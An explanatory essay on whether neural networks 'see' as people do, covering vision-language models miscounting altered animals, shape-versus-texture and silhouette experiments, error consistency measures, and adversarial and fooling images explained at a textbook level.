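# Do neural networks see as we do? Human-like descriptions of machine perception and how far human intuitions transfer

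## What it means to say that a network sees

Machine vision is the branch of computing that deals with extracting information from pictures. Since 2012 its leading programs have been deep networks, which consist of many layers of simple units and learn the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, from data. The design is so loosely based on the brain that the vision scientists Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, caution against taking the term "neural network" too literally. People who build and use these programs still describe them in terms of human sight, saying that a network "sees" a tumour or "recognises" a face. These words save time, but people who hear that a program sees something also tend to assume that it can do what a sighted person could do next.

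*BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which one such prediction fails. The researchers gave the model Qwen3.8-27B a picture of a five-legged wolf and asked how many legs the wolf had. In all ten runs the model answered four. In one run its written reasoning called the picture "a normal walking dog/canine", and the answer listed four legs by position, from the trailing hind leg to the extended front leg. Saying that the model sees a dog would be a fair report of the animal's general kind, but it would mislead listeners, who would also expect the model to notice a fifth leg in plain view.

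The picture comes from a test introduced in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025). Five leading models of that year scored 100% on the unaltered pictures and 2.5% on mammals with an extra leg. Newer models do much better. Qwen3.8-27B correctly answers 74.7% of a 128-question selection from the whole test, and GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the four commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tried, counted five legs on the wolf every time. So current models can still fail on the wolf, but that failure is no longer typical.

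### What goes in and what comes out

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. In a Stanford lecture, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) give the example of an 800 by 600 pixel colour photograph, which the computer receives as 1.44 million whole numbers between 0 and 255 (800 × 600 × 3), one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. An image classifier takes such a grid and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as dog, cat, truck and plane. The label with the highest score is its answer. The classifier does not return a position or a number of legs, so "the classifier sees a dog" means only that "dog" scored highest.

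A convolutional network gets from the grid to the scores by applying the same small filters across the whole picture, layer after layer. A filter is itself a little grid of weights. At each position the network multiplies the pixel values by the weights that lie over them, adds up the products and a constant, and typically replaces a negative result with zero. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, writes the result at row *i* and column *j* as

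F(i, j) = σ((K ∗ I)(i, j) + b)

where I is the image, K the filter, b the constant and σ the last step. Take a three-by-three filter with 1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and −1 on the right, and leave out the constant. Over an evenly grey patch the sum is 0. Over a patch with 200 down the left side and 50 down the right it is 600 − 150 = 450. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges that are bright on the left. The results from all positions form a new grid, and the next layer applies its own filters to that. Early layers end up responding to edges and simple textures, later ones to more complicated patterns, and a final layer turns the last grid into scores.

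A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and combines information across them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard version. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 512 by 512 yields 1,024 patches of 768 numbers each. The network multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) and adds a second vector that marks the patch's place. In the next step, called self-attention, the network computes how much weight each patch should give to each of the others and mixes their vectors in those proportions. After a number of such layers, the network computes the label scores from one extra vector that it has processed alongside the patches.

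The two designs have different built-in assumptions. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it treats a pattern in the left corner the same as one in the right, and it is built to process neighbouring pixels together. A vision transformer has to learn almost all of this from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks after training on about a million pictures, but matched or beat the best of them after training on 14 to 300 million. Neither design contains any rule that a dog seen from behind is still a dog, or that outline matters more than fur.

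A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. Qwen3.8-27B is one. The open model LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, has a particularly simple layout, and *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives the numbers for it. The program crops the picture to a square and divides it into 576 patches. A vision transformer computes a vector for each. A small connecting network converts these into vectors of the same length as those the language model uses for words, and the program places them in a row with the vectors of the user's question. From there the language model works as it would on text alone, producing one word or piece of a word at a time. If **v** stands for the image vectors and t₁, t₂ and so on for the pieces of text, the probability of a whole answer is

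p(t₁, …, tₙ | **v**) = p(t₁ | **v**) × p(t₂ | t₁, **v**) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, **v**)

Each new piece of text can depend on the picture and on all the text before it. Training determines how much it depends on each, and the formula holds even if the picture makes no difference.

The number of image vectors also matters. In the wolf picture, 84 vectors covered the animal, including 36 on its legs. Zhang and colleagues changed the step that turns patches into vectors so that 2,124 covered the same animal, and the model then answered "five" in all five runs.

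### How training sets the weights

A new network starts with random weights, so its first answers are no better than guesses. To train a classifier, a program feeds it pictures that people have labelled, turns its scores into probabilities and computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a dog, the error is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The program uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error, then shifts all the weights slightly that way. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. AlexNet, which made the method well known in 2012, learned in this way from 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Wichmann and Geirhos report that on 50,000 new pictures the correct label was missing from its top five guesses 16.4% of the time, compared with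 25.8% for the winner of the previous year's competition.

Captions can replace labels in training, and Vo's textbook describes two main ways of using them. In contrastive training, one network turns pictures into vectors and another does the same for captions, and the program adjusts both so that a picture's vector lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. In caption generation, the model predicts a human-written caption word by word, and the error is large when it gave the actual next word a low probability. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes two stages in LLaVA's training. The first stage uses pairs of pictures and texts to fit the image vectors to the language model's input. The second uses sets of picture, question and answer to adjust the connecting network and the language model together. By then the language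 model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, including statements that dogs have four legs.

In all these procedures the error depends only on the output, so a network that reaches the right label in an odd way gets the same score as one that reaches it the way a person would. The psychologist Arryn Robbins, in *AI's vision problem*, points out that this lets networks rely on shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in the training data but are not what people think the task is about. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) gives a deliberate example with a classifier much simpler than a deep network. The researchers picked 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

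### Five expectations behind "sees a dog"

When someone says that a network "sees", a listener may reasonably predict that it will do what nearly any sighted adult described in the same words would do. Such predictions are called licensed expectations here, and a perceptual word is accurate to the extent that its licensed expectations come true. Accuracy can vary with the pictures, so "sees" might be a good description of a network's work on daylight photographs but a poor one of its work on sketches. The same test applies to "recognises" and "looks at", but it is harder to apply to "understands", which researchers define in several ways.

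An engineer who says that a network "sees a dog" may mean only that it gave one label a high score. The phrase is fine between two people who share that convention, but a patient or a driver does not share it. Even specialists can be misled. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that they mislead themselves with the names they give their programs.

"The network sees a dog" licenses at least five expectations:

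1. The answer depends on the image, and in particular on the part of it that shows the dog.
2. Changes that people hardly notice do not alter the answer.
3. The answer survives changes of view, texture and style.
4. When the network makes mistakes, they resemble human mistakes.
5. What is easy for people is easy for the network.

In a sighted person these properties occur together, so one word can cover them all. Nothing in how a network is built or trained ensures that they occur together. A program that answered "dog" to every input would be stable under small changes and changes of view, even though its answer would not depend on the image at all.

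A model's answers can fail to depend on the image for a long time without anyone noticing. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model can answer a question about legs either by recognising the animal and recalling the usual number or by counting the visible legs. Both methods give four for a normal dog, so finding out which one the model used requires a picture of a dog with an altered number of legs. Wang and colleagues also found that models often had the ability to count but didn't use it. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, the largest model they tried gained 29.4 percentage points in counting legs on altered pictures, though it lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. Vo and colleagues had seen no such benefit in the models of 2025, so it seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

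Wrong counts don't always have the same cause. Dividing the picture more finely was enough to correct the count for the wolf. When Zhang and colleagues did the same with a picture of an Audi whose badge had five rings instead of four, the model still answered four in every run. In the reasoning they quote, the model named the brand before counting. It answered five only when they also wrote a counting procedure into its weights, and then in six of seven runs.

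A network needs different kinds of stability to handle small changes to an image and changes of view, because a change that looks small to a person can be large in pixel values. When the camera moves, every pixel changes, as Krishna (2026) notes in a University of Washington lecture, yet people hardly count that as a change to the dog. Wichmann and Geirhos show a photograph of bananas that a standard convolutional network labels a crocodile after a computed change of at most 1% to any pixel. A network could be stable under one kind of change but not the other. Stability is uneven even within one kind. Networks trained on one type of image distortion beat people on that type but improved little or not at all on the others.

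Two observers can each get nine pictures in ten right and miss different ones, so a network can be as accurate as people without making the same mistakes. Wichmann and Geirhos review a comparison of 52 networks with 90 people on distorted and other unusual pictures. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy, but even the best network agreed with people about which pictures were difficult only about half as well as people agreed with one another. The networks date from 2021 or earlier, so these results don't show how large the gap is today.

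Finally, people tend to judge how well a machine will do on a whole task by how hard they would find it themselves. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to give familiar things an unusual number of some part, for example giving a rabbit four ears. By majority vote, people who saw each picture for a few seconds chose the right number for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the edited ones. Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. The edited pictures were therefore only slightly harder for people but much harder for the models. About three quarters of the models' errors on edited pictures gave the usual number, as a person in a hurry might, so models can make human-like errors even on a task that is much harder for them than for people. A task can also be easier for a machine than for people, as with the practised distortions,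 so judging by our own difficulty can lead us to expect too little of a machine as well as too much.

All five expectations concern the relation between pictures and answers. An experimenter can record that relation without knowing whether any experience goes with it, so the test leaves open whether a network is conscious of the pictures. If a network met every expectation, we could rely on the word "sees" to predict what it will do, but someone who holds that experience requires a living body could accept all the results and still deny that the network has any. Failing the test wouldn't settle the question either, since a honeybee would do badly on several of the five, and hardly anyone would take its errors as proof that it has no visual experience.

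## Recognition experiments with people and networks

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline, the fur and the sofa behind it all suggest the same label, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them an observer used. Experimenters therefore alter pictures to separate these cues, then show the same altered pictures to people and to networks. Most of the results concern two of the five expectations: that an answer stays the same when the view, texture or style changes, and that a network's mistakes resemble human ones.

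### Shape against texture

The best-known pictures of this kind combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used hybrids such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They suspected that networks would classify these pictures by texture. AlexNet and many later classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Even a network that only recognises small patches, without combining them into a whole, classifies these photographs fairly well, so texture alone might be enough for the task that the networks had learned.

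People saw each hybrid for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories. If S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Shape bias, the percentage of choices that followed an object's shape rather than its texture, was about 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. When the same kind of network was trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label, its shape bias rose to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the training pictures.

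Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled 40 silhouettes with the surface texture of something else, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball or a camel with zebra stripes, and gave the pictures to VGG-19, another convolutional network. Its first answer matched the shape for five pictures and the texture for four. On average, the correct shape label ranked 209th out of 1,000, though people in pilot studies readily named all 40 shapes. The shape label was among the network's top five answers for seven of 20 man-made objects but only one of 20 animals.

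The shape bias also has a weakness as a measure, because its formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. VGG-19 scores 5/9, or 56%, which looks like a mild preference for shape. Yet it named the shape in only 5 of the 40 pictures, and its first answer matched neither cue in 31.

Some newer networks have a much stronger shape bias than earlier ones. In 2023, Google researchers reported 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, trained on about four billion images. The same year, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos turned image generators into classifiers. They added noise to a picture, had the generator remove it once for each candidate caption ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of an elephant"), and chose the caption whose result was closest to the original. The generator Imagen reached a shape bias of 99%, slightly higher than that of people. Deep networks therefore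 don't all prefer texture, though those that prefer shape are not necessarily good at recognising it.

In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) rendered 100 computer models of things such as elephants, mugs and helmets from 12 sides each and covered every view with 100 different textures, making 120,000 pictures. A second set showed the same views as flat silhouettes filled with texture, without shading or the shadows cast by one part of an object on another. They asked 125 students to name the shapes and compared them with five networks (three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and SWIN).

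| | Flat silhouette | With shading and shadows |
|---|---|---|
| People: correct shape | 87% | 92% |
| Networks: answer matches shape | 35% | 46% |
| Networks: answer matches texture | 27% | 19% |

The networks' average shape bias was 56% on the flat pictures and 70% on the shaded ones. They classified by shape more often than by texture, but were far worse than people at naming the shapes. Many earlier tests had removed the shading along with the original texture, which probably made networks look more dependent on texture than they are with ordinary objects.

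A network's measured shape bias depends a good deal on how experimenters make the pictures. The standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on these flat silhouettes, compared with 22% on the hybrids of 2018. Adding repainted photographs to its training raised the silhouette figure only to 58%, and training with blurred ones raised it to 59%. A reader can conclude little from a reported shape bias of 80% without knowing which pictures were used.

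### Whether the parts have to fit together

A network can also respond to an object's shape by detecting pieces of the outline, such as the curve of a beak, without detecting how the pieces fit together. Baker and colleagues tested this with silhouettes. When they kept the local pieces but broke up the overall arrangement, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as for the intact shapes. They also made silhouettes that kept the overall shape but had tiny serrations along the edge. People recognized these without difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify them correctly.

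Nicholas Baker and James Elder followed this up in 2022 with silhouettes they nicknamed "Frankensteins". They cut an animal's silhouette in two, turned one half round and rejoined the halves, which kept nearly all the local features but made the overall shape impossible for a real animal. This disrupted recognition in people but made little difference to the networks. York University's *Study* (2022) reports Elder's view that deep convolutional networks lack "configural shape perception", meaning sensitivity to how the parts are arranged, and that this could be dangerous in real applications.

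More recent networks still recognise silhouettes less well than people do. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no visible outline. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline. Every network did worse than people on the silhouettes, and none reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions.

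ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) reported the study under a headline that AI is not as good as humans at recognising objects, which is broader than the finding. The article's first sentence limits the claim to recognising objects by their general shape in distorted images. A network that does badly at this may still do very well on ordinary photographs.

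Some current systems can also name things from their outlines, whereas the convolutional networks of 2018 showed no ability to classify outline drawings. The AI tools described in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) recognised the outline of a banana and the silhouette of a bear. But they struggled to say which of two blob-like shapes matched a third, or to make out shapes that overlapped. The researchers borrowed these tests from those a neurologist might use with a stroke patient. We would expect a person who can name a bear from its silhouette to match blobs easily, so saying that these systems "recognise shapes" suggests they can do more than they can.

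A better test of configural shape would require a network to use the whole arrangement of parts, without penalizing it for also using texture. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure for this purpose. The same group has used pairs of pictures built from the same pieces in different arrangements, where one might show a rabbit and the other a different animal. An observer has to label both correctly, which it can't do from local texture alone. Scores varied widely across 86 networks, and some transformers trained without labels or with captions did best. Baker's conclusion that networks have no access to global shape was reasonable for the networks of 2018, but it does not hold for all later ones.

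### Shading and unfamiliar views

People recognise a chair almost at once from the side but take longer from behind or below. Shading can help with these views because it can show depth that the outline may not. Cutler and colleagues therefore divided their pictures into familiar views, in which the object faced the viewer or stood in profile, and unfamiliar views, in which it faced away and its most useful features were often hidden.

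Shading made no significant difference to people's accuracy on familiar views, which was about 95% with or without it, but it raised their accuracy on unfamiliar views from 85% to 94%. It helped the networks more on familiar views, adding 12 percentage points on average, compared with eight on unfamiliar ones. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, whereas networks use it as one more surface pattern, which helps most with the views that training pictures usually show.

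That explanation fits the results, but part of the contrast may arise because people had almost no room to improve on the familiar views, while the networks had plenty. The researchers also argue that shading cannot simply have made the pictures of unfamiliar views more distinctive, because after extra training a transformer classified them equally well with and without shading. This assumes that the trained network used all the information in the pictures, which is a reasonable starting point but hard to establish.

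Objects can also appear in unusual poses, such as on their side or upside down, even when the camera is in an ordinary place. People are very good at recognising objects in these poses. Most of the image networks and vision-language models tested by 2024 did much worse on them than on upright objects, though Google's Gemini 1.5 was an exception. A model's good performance on upright objects is therefore weak evidence that it will recognise the same objects in unusual poses.

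### Broken outlines

Cartoons and cave paintings consist of little more than lines, yet people recognise the animals in them. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) link this to contour integration, the joining of separate edges into one continuous outline. Their group at EPFL, a Swiss university, tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on pictures from 12 everyday categories, including bananas and shovels, in which only fragments of the outlines remained. They varied how much of each outline they showed to find the point at which recognition began to fail.

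Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) report in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* that people remained accurate when shown very little of an object's outline. Most of the networks scored barely above chance, which is about 8% with 12 equally likely categories. Networks came close to human accuracy only when trained on around five billion images.

The experiment also compared short line segments, which pointed along the original outline, with dots, which marked positions on it but had no direction. People did better with the segments, which suggests that they used direction to connect one piece to the next. Networks that also did better with segments tended to recognise more of the objects, and the advantage of segments over dots grew with the size of the training set. Lonnqvist and colleagues also found that training networks to integrate contours gave them a high shape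 bias. Contour integration is therefore a likely reason why some networks do better, which accuracy scores alone would not show.

Children learn to recognize objects from far fewer examples than neural networks do. In 2025, the psychologist Vladislav Ayzenberg and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that children as young as three could identify objects from sparse or disrupted outlines shown for a tenth of a second. Various models did worse than the children, and those that matched them had learned from more examples of objects than a child could possibly have experienced. So a large network that performs like a person may have needed much more experience to do so. Someone who expects a system to learn a new kind of object as quickly as a child does could be badly wrong.

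### Agreement about which pictures are hard

Error consistency is how far two observers err on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The usual measure of it is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 0.85 of the pictures, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or 0.17. If they agree on 0.95, it is 0.13/0.18, or 0.72.

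Over a large set, each observer misses ten pictures in every hundred. If their errors were unrelated, they would have one miss in common. A kappa of 0.17 means that they share two or three of the ten, and 0.72 means seven or eight. The raw agreement of 85% is high almost entirely because both observers are usually right.

A low kappa may reflect unequal accuracy as well as different errors. If one observer is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, expected agreement is 0.58. Even if the weaker observer misses every picture that the better one misses, their agreement is only 0.70, so kappa can't exceed 0.29. Kappa also ignores which wrong answer an observer gave, so mistaking a wolf for a husky counts the same as mistaking it for a teapot.

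More training data has brought networks' errors closer to people's. Lonnqvist and colleagues note that in the comparison of 52 networks and 90 people reviewed by Wichmann and Geirhos, the networks with the most training data made the most human-like errors, while those with less data made more idiosyncratic ones. Vision transformers have also done well in such comparisons. Cutler and colleagues chose ViT for their further experiments partly because earlier work had found it among the best available models of human performance. The generative classifiers of 2023 raised error consistency again, though less dramatically than shape bias.

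That trend does not hold for some of the most accurate recent networks, which predict human behaviour less well than earlier, less accurate ones did. Once a network is about as accurate as people, further gains can come from cues that people don't use, and its remaining errors need not become more human. Some models' mistakes therefore partly resemble ours, but accuracy is not a reliable guide to which models these are.

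### Architecture or training

Many comparisons can't show whether networks differ from people because of their architecture or their training. A different set of pictures or a different task might be enough to remove differences that come from training, but more pictures may never remove those that come from architecture. In Cutler's experiment, ViT relied least on texture and SWIN most, although both are transformers. SWIN lets only nearby patches exchange information, which could explain the result, but ViT had also trained on about 300 times as many images.

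In *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026) held the training data constant. They used point clouds, sets of dots scattered over the surface of an invisible object. People watched each cloud rotate for three seconds and then chose one of ten labels, such as piano, lamp or chair. The networks received each dot's three-dimensional coordinates. One was a convolution-based model that compares each dot with others that have similar features. The other, Point Transformer, combines information from dots close together in space and reduces the number of dots from stage to stage, so later stages work on a coarser version of the object.

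With all 1,024 dots, both networks came close to human accuracy. With only a fifth of the dots, people were right 86.4% of the time and Point Transformer 87.1%, but the convolution-based model fell to 48.6%. Fu and colleagues also compared which objects people and each network mistook for which others. Point Transformer's confusions correlated at 0.75 with people's, where 1 is a perfect match, and the other model's correlation was weaker. Unlike kappa, this comparison takes account of which wrong answers were given.

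The researchers altered Point Transformer to find the source of its advantage, and found that most of it depended on the gradual reduction in the number of dots. Architecture clearly mattered, but because of this reduction, which other kinds of networks could also include, rather than the transformer's attention mechanism. The two original models also differed in size (9.58 million weights against 1.81 million), so comparing them isolates the effect of architecture less well than testing the altered versions.

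Other experiments have removed a difference between networks and people without changing the network's architecture. Doshi (2025) found that convolutional networks trained to recognise objects did not link contours as people do, but could learn to with further training. John (2025) notes in *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* that these networks did not need feedback connections, which return information from later layers to earlier ones, and that they did best when trained on gently curved contours. People also detect such contours most easily. Networks that learn from several views of a scene have recently matched people on a test of three-dimensional shape, which weakens the case that current architectures have a fixed limit.

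Cutler and colleagues nevertheless suspect that current networks can't form a full three-dimensional description of an object, though their own results make this hard to settle. They trained all of ViT's weights further on shaded objects in familiar views. It then classified flat silhouettes in unfamiliar views with 97.2% accuracy, compared with 85% for people. It might have learned something about shape that holds across views, or it might have learned to ignore everything except the outline. Either could explain the high score. The training and test pictures also came from the same 100 computer models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the skill would transfer to new objects.

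The evidence suggests that a network's architecture affects what it learns easily, and that training can change its behaviour a great deal. But extra training on one visual task often does not make a network more human-like on others. An engineer who corrects a network's weakness in recognising silhouettes therefore still has to test it separately on broken outlines and odd poses.

### Performance and competence

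An observer can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the test prevents the ability from showing. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence (what a system can do) and performance (what it does under particular conditions) to comparisons of people and machines. Firestone argued that researchers should give both comparable limits before they infer from different performance that the underlying abilities differ. Baker and colleagues had noted a version of this difficulty, which they called the latency problem, in which a network may contain usable information about shape but texture outweighs it in the network's answers.

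Differences in viewing time can make a comparison unfair. A standard classifier processes a picture in a single pass through its layers, while a person with several seconds can look again and reconsider. Geirhos and colleagues limited their participants to a fifth of a second, whereas Cutler's pictures stayed on the screen until the student answered. In the work on unusual poses, people lost their advantage over networks when they had only a brief glimpse, so much of their lead must have depended on extra processing time. But hurried people and networks made different errors, so people were not good models of the networks even when their time was restricted. Extra time also cannot explain why three-year-olds did so well with a tenth of a second.

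The format of the answer can also favour either people or networks. Cutler's students had ten keys, one for each category, but the networks had learned 1,000 narrower labels, so the researchers added up the probabilities of the labels in each category. "Fish" included 11 labels, such as goldfish and eel, while "mug" had only one. If a network recognised nothing and spread its probability evenly over the labels, "fish" would score eleven times as high as "mug". A network could therefore score lower than a student partly because of how the experimenters converted its answer, although this doesn't show that the format caused the networks' errors.

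Cutler and colleagues also told people whether to name the shape or the texture. They could not instruct a classifier this way, so they recorded its top label. To check whether this difference explained the human advantage, they counted every texture answer as a correct shape answer. The networks still scored only about 61% on flat pictures, compared with 87% for people, so the missing instruction could not explain the whole gap.

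Retraining only a network's final layer comes closer to giving it an instruction. The earlier layers continue to extract the same information, and the final layer learns which of it to use for the new question. When Cutler and colleagues did this with ViT, its accuracy on the shapes of shaded objects rose from 62% to 97.7%. On flat silhouettes, which it had not trained on, it reached 83.4%. The earlier layers had already been extracting much of the information about shape, but the original final layer had not used it well. This is an example of the latency problem, and the low scores in the table therefore underestimate what at least one of the networks could do.

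The retrained network still had the advantage of learning from tens of thousands of labelled pictures of the test objects, while the students had ten practice trials before each task in the main shape and texture experiment. Giving both the same number of examples would not be entirely fair either, because the students already had about 18 years of visual experience. An experimenter has to decide which differences in experience would distort the comparison.

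When asked to name the texture of the flat pictures, Cutler's students were right 56% of the time, compared with the 10% that guessing would give. People can therefore recognise texture despite their strong preference for shape. Similarly, a network that prefers texture may still have information about shape.

For someone who relies on a system, though, its performance in actual use matters more than an ability that retraining might reveal. Saying that a network "recognises the object" leads people to expect better performance than they will get from one that currently labels silhouettes badly, even if it could learn to recognise them. A developer deciding whether to retrain or replace the network has more reason to care about its underlying competence.

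## Images built to expose differences

Experimenters use silhouettes and hybrids of shape and texture to test for differences they already suspect. A computer can also use a network's weights to search for pictures that the network and people respond to differently. Most of these pictures would never turn up in ordinary use, but they are a harder test than photographs of the expectation that changes people hardly notice will not alter the network's answer. Some also show what the network ignores.

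### Tiny changes that alter the answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, changed pictures that AlexNet had labelled correctly, so slightly that the two versions were hard to tell apart. AlexNet labelled the changed versions "ostrich". A small change computed to alter a network's answer is called an adversarial perturbation.

To find one, the researchers picked a wrong label *l* and looked for the smallest change *r* such that

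f(x + r) = l

where x is the picture and f(x) the network's label for it. They had no exact way to solve this, so their program adjusted *r* step by step, keeping it small while reducing the error that the network would have if *l* were the right label. In effect this is training turned around: the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

The search worked for every picture the researchers tried, on every network they studied. Random changes did much less damage. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Computed changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

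The perturbations also caused errors in networks that weren't used to find them. In one comparison of two small digit classifiers, changes computed for one made the other misclassify 20.3% of the digits, while stronger random noise caused no errors. The weakness therefore can't come only from how one network happened to be trained.

### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation that needs only addition and multiplication. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "dog" by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels supplies 150,528 inputs, which we can scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that we change every input by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

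If we raise the inputs that have positive weights and lower those that have negative ones, every move pushes the score the same way. The total shift is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If we choose the direction of each move at random, most of the moves cancel. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388:

388 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

Each input moves the same distance in both cases, but the matched moves have 388 times the effect. Suppose the classifier turns a score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 3 gives "dog" a probability of 95%. Subtracting 5.9 lowers the score to −2.9 and the probability to 5%, while a shift of 0.015 makes no visible difference. An engineer who checks a classifier by adding random noise could easily conclude that it is stable.

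Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect in a real classifier of this simple kind, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by a quarter of the full range, in the direction set by its weight, raised the error rate to 99%. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

For a deep network, the researchers used calculus to find whether raising each input would increase or reduce the error, then moved every input by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

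η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

Here η is the perturbation, ε the size of each move and ∇ₓ J the slope of the error with respect to the inputs. This "fast gradient sign method" needs only one step. In the best-known example, a network shown a photograph of a panda gave the label "gibbon" a probability of 0.993.

In a linear classifier, the most harmful change depends only on the weights, so the same pattern works on every picture, but in a deep network the slope varies from picture to picture and can change as a picture is altered. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly in the neighbourhood of a picture. Many deep networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends. The paper found that the original and perturbed pictures lay on different pieces, and that there were significantly more bends in the adversarial direction than in a random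 one. The linear arithmetic therefore shows how tiny changes can have a large combined effect, but it does not fully explain what happens in a deep network.

The example also assumes that the weights stay the same size as inputs are added, but a classifier with more inputs may learn smaller weights. It doesn't explain why people cope so much better, since our visual system combines many inputs too.

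Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training as a remedy. Throughout training, they computed perturbations against the network's current weights and taught the network to label the perturbed pictures correctly. This reduced one digit classifier's error rate on perturbed digits from 89.4% with ordinary training to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as we would expect if the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out.

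### Patterns that networks label with confidence

A search can also begin without a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used a program modelled on evolution to make what they called fooling images. For each of AlexNet's 1,000 labels, the program kept the highest-scoring picture so far. It repeatedly picked one of these pictures, altered it at random and ran it through the network. If the new version beat the best score for any label, it replaced that label's picture.

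In one version of the experiment, the program altered individual pixels, which produced pictures like television static. After 20,000 rounds, AlexNet's median confidence in these pictures was only about 22%, though for 45 labels the program found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. In the other version, the program altered a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns with repeated shapes. AlexNet's median confidence in these patterns reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, similar to its confidence on natural pictures.

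A classifier of this kind has to divide a total probability of 1 among its labels, and no label means "none of these". It therefore has to give an answer even for static, but the answer doesn't have to get 99%, because the network could spread the probability thinly over all the labels. Nguyen and colleagues added a label for fooling images and retrained the networks. With digit classifiers, new searches still found fooling images, even after many rounds of retraining.

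The researchers themselves judged the pictures unrecognisable, but noted that many contained something typical of the label, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or orange against blue for a starfish. When they erased some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had counted as further evidence. A person would take a dozen pairs of fox ears as a sign that the picture does not show a fox. The result fits the silhouette experiments of Baker and colleagues, in which networks of the same period responded to pieces of an object however the pieces were arranged.

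### Pictures that match inside the network

Perturbations show that a network can respond to differences that people ignore. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tests whether networks also ignore differences that matter to people. It uses model metamers, which are artificial images that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image does.

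The researchers recorded the activity that a photograph produced in one layer, started again from random noise, and adjusted the noise until it produced nearly the same activity. They kept a result only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and the two matched much more closely than randomly chosen pictures do. Later layers receive only what earlier layers pass on, so two pictures that match in one layer also match in all the layers after it.

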